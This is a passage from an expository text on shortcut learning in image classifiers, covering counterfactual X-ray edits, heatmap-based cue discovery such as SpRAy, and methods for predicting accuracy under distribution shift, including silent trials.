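The test is also impossible in some of the worst datasets. In the COVID-19 collections that took each class from a different source, holding out either source would have left only one class for training. Counting labels by source would have revealed the problem immediately.

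### Changing one cue

Once a team suspects a particular cue, it can change only that cue and see whether the model's output changes. Swapping the metal markers on two X-rays or pasting a vehicle onto a different background takes ordinary image editing and no retraining. Adding a disease to an X-ray without altering anything else is harder.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor for this purpose. It combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from written descriptions, with an existing method for modifying images, and neither needed retraining. A user supplies a real X-ray and names a finding, which the editor adds while trying to preserve the patient's anatomy.

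Two radiologists checked 800 edited images without knowing which finding each edit was meant to add. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six findings, including pneumonia, effusion and a lung mass, the intended finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. Emphysema and small nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them.

Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no findings, added one finding to each and looked at how four existing models scored the other five. If a model recognizes each disease by its own signs, adding fluid around the lungs shouldn't make it predict a hernia. All four models changed their predictions for findings other than the one added. In ElixrB, the effect was strongest for pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs), whose scores typically rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was affected least, but adding a lung mass still raised its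 scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

The models seem to have learned that a patient with one disease probably has others. This could do harm in a new hospital where the same diseases occur together less often.

Some of the changes may have been correct, though. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images to which the editor had added edema, and in 35% to 50% of those with other added findings, so a model that reported one would often have been right. The editor might also leave traces that affect the models. Running X-rays through it without requesting a disease would help test for this.

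The edited images also helped in training. A model trained on both real and edited NIH images had an AUC of 0.901 for edema on NIH test images, compared with 0.766 for a similar model trained only on real images. On PadChest, which supplied no training images for either model, AUC rose for five of the six findings. The largest gain was for hernia, from 0.784 to 0.898. AUC for lung masses fell from 0.841 to 0.833.

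The retrained network relied less on other diseases, but it sometimes made the opposite mistake and underestimated one finding when another was present. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the edits, which added only one finding at a time.

### Cues tied to patients' traits

Age and race are difficult to edit in an X-ray. Age can also be medically relevant, so a network that uses it may be using a legitimate risk factor, an unreliable shortcut or both. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the network rather than the image.

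Brown and colleagues gave a network two outputs, one for a disease and one for the patient's age, both computed from the same internal features. During training, errors in the age output also adjusted those features, and the researchers multiplied these adjustments by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, for a total of 125 networks per task.

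For each network, they measured three things:

- They measured how strongly it encoded age by freezing its features and training a simple model to predict age from them.
- They measured overall performance with the AUC.
- They measured unfairness by how much the rates of missed disease and false alarms varied with age.

Brown and colleagues count it as shortcut learning when unfairness rises consistently as the encoding of age gets stronger, without a considerable gain in performance.

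The researchers tested the method on effusion in the NIH X-rays. Patients with effusion were only about three years older on average than those without it. The rank correlation between the strength of age encoding and unfairness was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22. When they removed some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, no significant correlation remained. The wider gap also raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901, so ordinary testing would have favored the less fair networks.

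The experiment also shows why it isn't enough to find that a model encodes a trait. Some networks trained on the balanced data encoded age about as strongly as others trained on the biased data. The first group's performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for the second group.

In another test, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair when predicting an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original, so the shortcut could apparently be removed without losing accuracy.

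A skin-disease model also performed unequally by age when it identified acne. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model encoded age strongly, but the correlation between encoding and unfairness was not significant (0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was only slightly weaker than the 0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

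The method needs a record of the trait, many training runs and enough patients in each group to measure error rates. It indicates whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does.

### Searching for cues with heatmaps

A team with no particular cue in mind can look for one with a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Researchers often call a model that relies on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Steinmann and colleagues recount that the horse was responding to his questioners' facial expressions.

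Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. They made heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of unit j, then unit i receives

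R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received, and all the pixels' shares add up to the original output.

On some pictures of horses, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. To confirm that the classifier used it, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, which greatly weakened the evidence for a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse. A neural network trained on the same pictures used the horse and rider instead, although both models scored well on the usual test.

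Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so the researchers developed a method called SpRAy to group them:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which treats them as points in a network with stronger links between more similar ones.
4. Look for groups that are clearly separate from the rest, and have a person inspect them.

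SpRAy found four groups of horse images. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait images in one group and landscape images in the other.

SpRAy also found a cue that people had missed when they looked through the neural network's heatmaps. The network required square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of those that weren't square. In airplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

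### When nobody knows the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on models trained with cues they had planted. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one chosen class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the model's answers to the chosen class. For the clean models used as a comparison, the figure was below 10%.

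Heatmaps could reveal a visible cue when the researchers knew where to look. For the tag on hand X-rays, they compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from a clean model still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on images with the tag added, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. The methods were poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

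Adebayo and colleagues imitated a search for an unknown cue by comparing heatmaps from the two kinds of model on images without the tag. They concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem. The heatmaps did differ, since three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for similarity, which is weak on the paper's scale. But a team with a single model has no clean model to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

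*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. The two papers partly address different questions, because an explanation can contain information about a cue without enabling a person to recognize it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a model that relied on a planted cue was 4 without an explanation. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3 among participants who had not been warned about possible cues. It fell to 2 only among those who had been warned and were given TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user defines with examples. Explanations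 therefore made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the model without a warning.

The success of Lapuschkin and colleagues fits these results, because the source tag was visible and appeared in many of the pictures they examined. They confirmed its effect by cutting and pasting it. Heatmaps are most useful for suggesting cues to test in this way.

### Rare counterexamples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy and several correction methods with much less data. For four of their five datasets, they used only 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the harder version of each, the cue matched the label in 98% of images. This left eight training images and two validation images for each combination of cue and label that didn't match.

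Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. On Camelyon17 tumor patches with the hospital as the cue, a network's accuracy was 99.0% in validation but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of label and hospital.

SpRAy worked well when the cue was the brightness of the background behind a colored square, but poorly with more complicated cues. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on pictures of faces, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. When the cue was gender, used to predict blond hair, the researchers could not obtain usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the groups by hand.

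In some of these failures, SpRAy may have found real cues that the researchers had not planned. It grouped some Camelyon17 patches by a black bar across the image, which appeared only in the healthy class, and grouped faces by background color. The researchers had no labels to check whether these cues were real.

They also compared five ways of correcting a network, giving four of them the true cue labels. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. CFKD, which needs no cue labels, edits images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four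 combinations of label and cue. The first four rows are the harder versions.

| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Worst-group training | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
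| Tumors, hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine dataset versions. But in the milder version of the tumor task it made no difference, and last-layer retraining did best. CFKD also had an advantage in the comparison because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images the network had already memorized. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

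Counterexamples were so scarce that it was hard even to choose the best version of a corrected network. When a rare group has two validation images, one image changes the group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points. For blond hair, the P-ClArC setting that did best in validation was not the best in testing. A team that wants to correct a cue may therefore gain more by collecting a few dozen more counterexamples than by trying another method.

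Requiring several detection methods to agree can reduce false alarms. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 methods in a free toolkit and tested 12 of them on artificial data. Three methods detected a cue every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms but also missed the weakest cue, which only five methods detected. The toolkit tests for traits encoded in a model's features, so agreement among its methods doesn't show that the model's decisions depend on those traits. Users also have to specify which traits to test for, such as sex or age.

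All these tests require that someone suspects the cue or that it varies in the available data. If every training image comes from one scanner, a team can't hold out a scanner or train a network to tell scanners apart. It can simulate another scanner by changing the brightness or adding noise, but only for the differences it thinks of. Heatmaps and masking may reveal an unsuspected cue in a particular part of the image, but they work poorly for a cue spread across the whole image, including the target.

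## Predicting failure from a sample of the new place

A sample of images from the new place can reveal differences that nobody thought to simulate. These images are often easy to get but slow to label, because a label may require a laboratory test or a visit to a field. So researchers have looked for ways to predict a model's accuracy from unlabeled images alone.

The test of predicting an image's source works here too. A team trains a classifier to tell whether an image comes from the old place or the new one, and tests it on equal numbers of each. If the classifier is right significantly more than 50% of the time, the two places produce different images.

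Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried this on pictures of digits and small objects that they had altered, for example by adding noise or rotating them. The classifier detected 21% of the alterations with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. Comparing the output probabilities that an existing model gave for old and new images took less computation and detected more of the alterations, 47% with 100 images and 79% with 10,000.

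Neither check shows whether a difference lowers a model's accuracy. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on objects seen from one side and tested it on the other side. They detected the change, but the model was still accurate. They even found a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Networks can tell most hospitals and scanners apart, so with enough images this kind of check will detect a difference almost everywhere.

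### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence, a method that estimates a model's accuracy on new images from its confidence. A team runs the model on labeled home images that were not used in training. If the model gets 90% of them right, the team finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of them. The predicted accuracy is the share of new images on which the model's confidence exceeds that same level.

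The prediction was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new test pictures collected to imitate ImageNet's, and by 2.7 points on the satellite images of land use. The error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the new pictures showed unfamiliar varieties of the classes the model had learned.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks instead of one. They noticed that when networks move to a new environment, the rate at which they agree with each other often changes in the same way as their accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so their method works like this:

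1. Train several networks on the home data, or save copies of one network at different stages of training.
2. For each pair of networks, measure how often they give the same answer on home images and on new ones.
3. Convert these rates with the function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Then fit a line: Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(home agreement) + b.
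4. If the points lie close to the line, put each network's home accuracy into the same formula to predict its accuracy in the new place.

For CIFAR-10.1, a remade test set for the CIFAR-10 object pictures, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the original test set has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The formula gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line through the networks' true accuracies gives 87.9%.

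A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight datasets where agreement followed a line. Agreement did not follow a line on Camelyon17's tumor patches or on camera-trap pictures, and its errors there were 5.5 and 5.0 points. Thresholded confidence was off by about 12 points on both. The team can check whether the line fits without using labels. The line explained over 99% of the variation in agreement on the satellite images but only 23% on Camelyon17.

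A good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because if every network relies on the same cue, they can all agree in the new place and all be wrong.

### What unlabeled images can't reveal

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy for every kind of change. Accuracy depends on how images relate to labels in the new place, and many relations can fit the same unlabeled images.

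The invented tank example shows why. In the reversed environment, shape agrees with the label 85% of the time and mud 5%. In a second invented environment, an army puts inflatable decoys on dry ground and hides its real tanks under covers in the mud, so shape agrees with the label only 15% of the time and mud 95%. Both environments produce the same mix of these two features, with shape and mud indicating the same label in 18.5% of photographs. But a predictor that follows the mud is right 5% of the time in the first environment and 95% in the second.

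The team can estimate how often mud still agrees with the label if it assumes that shape still agrees with the label 85% of the time and that the two features' errors are still independent. If mud agrees with the label in a share m of the photographs, then shape and mud indicate the same label in a share 0.85m + 0.15(1 − m). Setting this equal to 0.185 gives m = 0.05, so the team would know to stop trusting the mud. The same calculation would also give 0.05 with the decoys, where that answer would be badly wrong.

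*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) tests a method that uses unlabeled data to decide when to rely on a cue. In simulations, two changes produced identical unlabeled data, but the cue was worth keeping under one and worth dropping under the other when that change was large. The method could not distinguish the two changes, so it kept the cue equally often in both cases, and its error fell between the errors of always keeping the cue and never keeping it.

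### Why confidence stays high

A carried cue looks the same in the new place as it did in training, so it can keep a model confident after it has stopped being useful. In the tank example, the home predictor is 99% confident when shape and mud agree and 77% confident when they conflict. On average, that gives:

| Place | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 95% | 95% |
| Mud equally common with and without tanks | 88% | 50% |
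| Relation reversed | 81% | 5% |

Confidence falls because conflicts become more common, but it falls far too little. The Air Force's target-recognition program was also confident while mostly wrong, though nobody has shown that a cue was responsible.

Garg and colleagues proved that thresholded confidence can work even with a carried cue, in a version of Nagarajan and colleagues' simple task where the core feature always determines the label. In that task, all the errors and all the low-confidence images are cases where the cue contradicts the label, so both increase as such cases become more common. The proof also assumes that the core feature looks the same in both places. If the clearest examples are missing from the new place, the method overestimates accuracy.

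Failure has been harder to predict on real datasets with strong cues. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They scored each method on how well it ranked the models by accuracy on the new data, from 1 for a perfect ranking through 0 for no relation to −1 for a reversed ranking. They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7.

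| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Satellite images of land use | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Tumor patches (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Hair color in faces (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

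In the last three rows, the new data consist only of the subgroup on which models usually do worst. For CelebA this is blond men, because most blond people in the training pictures are women. Models often classify these men as non-blond with high confidence.

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to spurious correlations. They tested this by splitting another dataset by type of object, which creates subgroups without such correlations, and the methods they tried worked reasonably well. This supports their explanation, although the test also used a different dataset. The NICO++ result shows that a new background isn't enough to make these methods fail. Yu and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds there mostly change how the pictures look, not how they relate to the labels.

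### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another safeguard is to reject individual images that look unfamiliar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 70% of each group had the matching background, water or land. The researchers set a detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures, then gave it pictures with neither kind of bird. It wrongly accepted 74% of those showing water or land scenes, but only 37% of unrelated pictures, such as images of numbers. The networks classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

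Scenery also resembles the training pictures for reasons other than a learned cue. When the background had no link to the type of bird, the detector still accepted 60% of the scenes, but only 19% of the unrelated pictures. When there was a link, it accepted 74% of the scenes and 37% of the unrelated pictures. The rise for scenes is uncertain because their results varied by about 12 points between training runs. The rise for unrelated pictures is surprising because they didn't contain the cue.

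Two detectors that used the networks' internal features instead of their final output accepted fewer than 1% of the unrelated pictures, but 58% and 69% of the scenes. At a new site, a detector like this could accept an empty muddy field as familiar, and the model would report a tank.

Kolluru and colleagues compared well-timed and mistimed crop images of the same eight areas, and the classifier's uncertainty was higher for the mistimed images in all eight. They ran the classifier 20 times on each image with random parts of its final stage switched off, averaged the outputs and measured entropy, which is how widely the probabilities were spread among the classes. At Urbana, Illinois, entropy rose from 0.68 to 1.24. The researchers concluded that the model's ordinary confidence did not reveal the problem in seven of the eight areas. At Urbana, confidence fell from 78% to 57%, while accuracy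 fell by 66 points.

That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the two measures were held to different standards. Entropy counted as a success if it rose at all, while confidence counted as a failure if it fell less than accuracy did. Entropy also rose in an area where accuracy fell by only 3 points, so a rise doesn't show how serious the problem is. A user in a new region would also have no well-timed run to compare with.

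The kind of change may also matter. Mistimed images show crops at growth stages the model rarely saw in training, whereas the water behind a bird looks the same as it did in training.

### Accuracy on the line

A team that can't estimate accuracy in the new place still has to choose a model. *Accuracy on the Line* supports choosing the one that does best at home. Its experiments covered more than 3,000 models, and on many datasets the models that were more accurate at home were also more accurate elsewhere. After the Φ⁻¹ conversion that Baek and colleagues also use, a straight line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models on the satellite images of land use. Changing a model's design, its training time or the amount of home data usually moved it along the same line.

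This seems to conflict with the cases in earlier sections. If models often improve in their original deployment by using cues that fail elsewhere, the best models in the original deployment should do worse in new ones.

Camelyon17 was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks many times on this dataset, varying the number of passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to go with lower accuracy at the new one. The team found similar patterns, to differing extents, in four of five other datasets.

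Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney's group kept only networks trained for the same number of passes and plotted all ten together, the pattern disappeared.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation even without a spurious cue.

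### Images on which better models do worse

Average accuracy over all the new images can hide the fact that two models' ranking has reversed on most of them. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A in the original deployment. On 77% of the new images, A is 75% accurate and B is 73% accurate. On the other 23%, A is 50% accurate and B is 90% accurate. Overall, B is 77% accurate and A is 69% accurate, even though B is less accurate on the larger group.

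Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the home data and recorded which of the new images each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, gives every new image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

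correlation(home accuracy, accuracy on selected images) + λ(S − total weight)²

The first term pushes the program toward images on which the better home models do worse. The second keeps the size of the selection near a chosen number, S, and λ sets how strictly. The researchers repeated the search for different sizes. These were the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| New data | Images or texts | Largest subset | Share |
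|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Animals at a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

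For the X-rays, the models had to decide whether a patient had any of a set of conditions. The correlation between their accuracy on the home X-rays and on the new ones was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000.

A program that searches for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. For the X-rays, the correlation was weaker but still negative when the two sets of models had different kinds of design. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the program wasn't just picking hard images. It wasn't mainly picking one class either, because 39% of the selected X-rays had no finding, compared with 38% of all the X-rays.

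These controls show that the reversal is real for those images, but not that spurious cues caused it. Wrong or inconsistent labels could have a similar effect. If a program mislabels some of the new hospital's X-rays, a better model will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose, which could be small, as in the invented example.

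Some of the selected images suggest a cue. At the new camera trap, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out tended to show bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. The researchers had no comparable explanation for tissue slides.

OODSelect can't serve as an early warning, because it needs a label for every new image to determine which models were right. It is more useful for finding weaknesses in public test collections, and the researchers have released their subsets so that others can test models on them. A team choosing a model should compare the candidates on labeled images from the new place, and look at results for groups of images as well as the average.

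### How many labels a team needs

A small random sample is enough to detect a large failure. If a model is right with probability p, the 95% margin of error for n independent images is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 labels and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points. If the model scored 95% at the original site, the team can be confident that its accuracy is lower at the new one. For a subgroup of 20 images at the same accuracy, the margin is about 18 points, so the true figure could be near 62% or near 98%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

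Failure is harder to predict from a sample when the cases of interest are rare. At Indiana, where 1% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, a random sample of 100 would contain one case on average, and finding 20 cases would take about 2,000 X-rays. Even 20 cases give little information about rare mistakes. A gun detector that finds all 20 test guns could still miss as many as 14% of guns, because a detector with that miss rate has a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

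The formula also assumes independent images, so patches from one tissue slide or pixels from one field count for much less.

If the team suspects a particular cue, it can test it by labeling, for example, 50 images in which the cue points to the right answer and 50 in which it points to the wrong one. If the model scored 90% on the first group and 60% on the second, the difference would be 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. That would be good evidence that the errors follow the cue. To estimate the model's overall accuracy in the new place, the team would need to weight the two scores by how common each kind of image is there.

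A team that doesn't suspect a particular cue can follow Rabanser and colleagues' suggestion and label the images that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones with far fewer labels than images. The method will tend to miss a cue that looks the same as before but whose relation to the label has changed, so the team should also label some images chosen at random.

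### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on real cases as they arrive, but nobody sees or acts on its output. The team stores each prediction and later compares it with the diagnosis, inspection or field visit that settles the case.

A sample from the new site tests the model on that site's mix of cases, its machines and the stage of work at which people would use the model. For example, a pneumothorax detector in an emergency department would receive X-rays taken before anyone had inserted a chest drain.

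But ordinary work doesn't label every case. Doctors order further tests mostly for patients who already worry them, so a disease that both the doctor and the model miss may never be counted. The team can reduce this problem by arranging a careful second reading of a random sample of the cases that nobody followed up. At a weapons checkpoint, the team would also have to send test weapons through.

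A silent trial also doesn't test how people respond to the model, so it would not have caught the overlooked cancellation at Kenwood High School. A short trial can also miss problems. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day, 1% of them showing pneumonia, would need about 20 days to collect 20 cases, and a summer trial of a vehicle detector would not show how it performs on snow.
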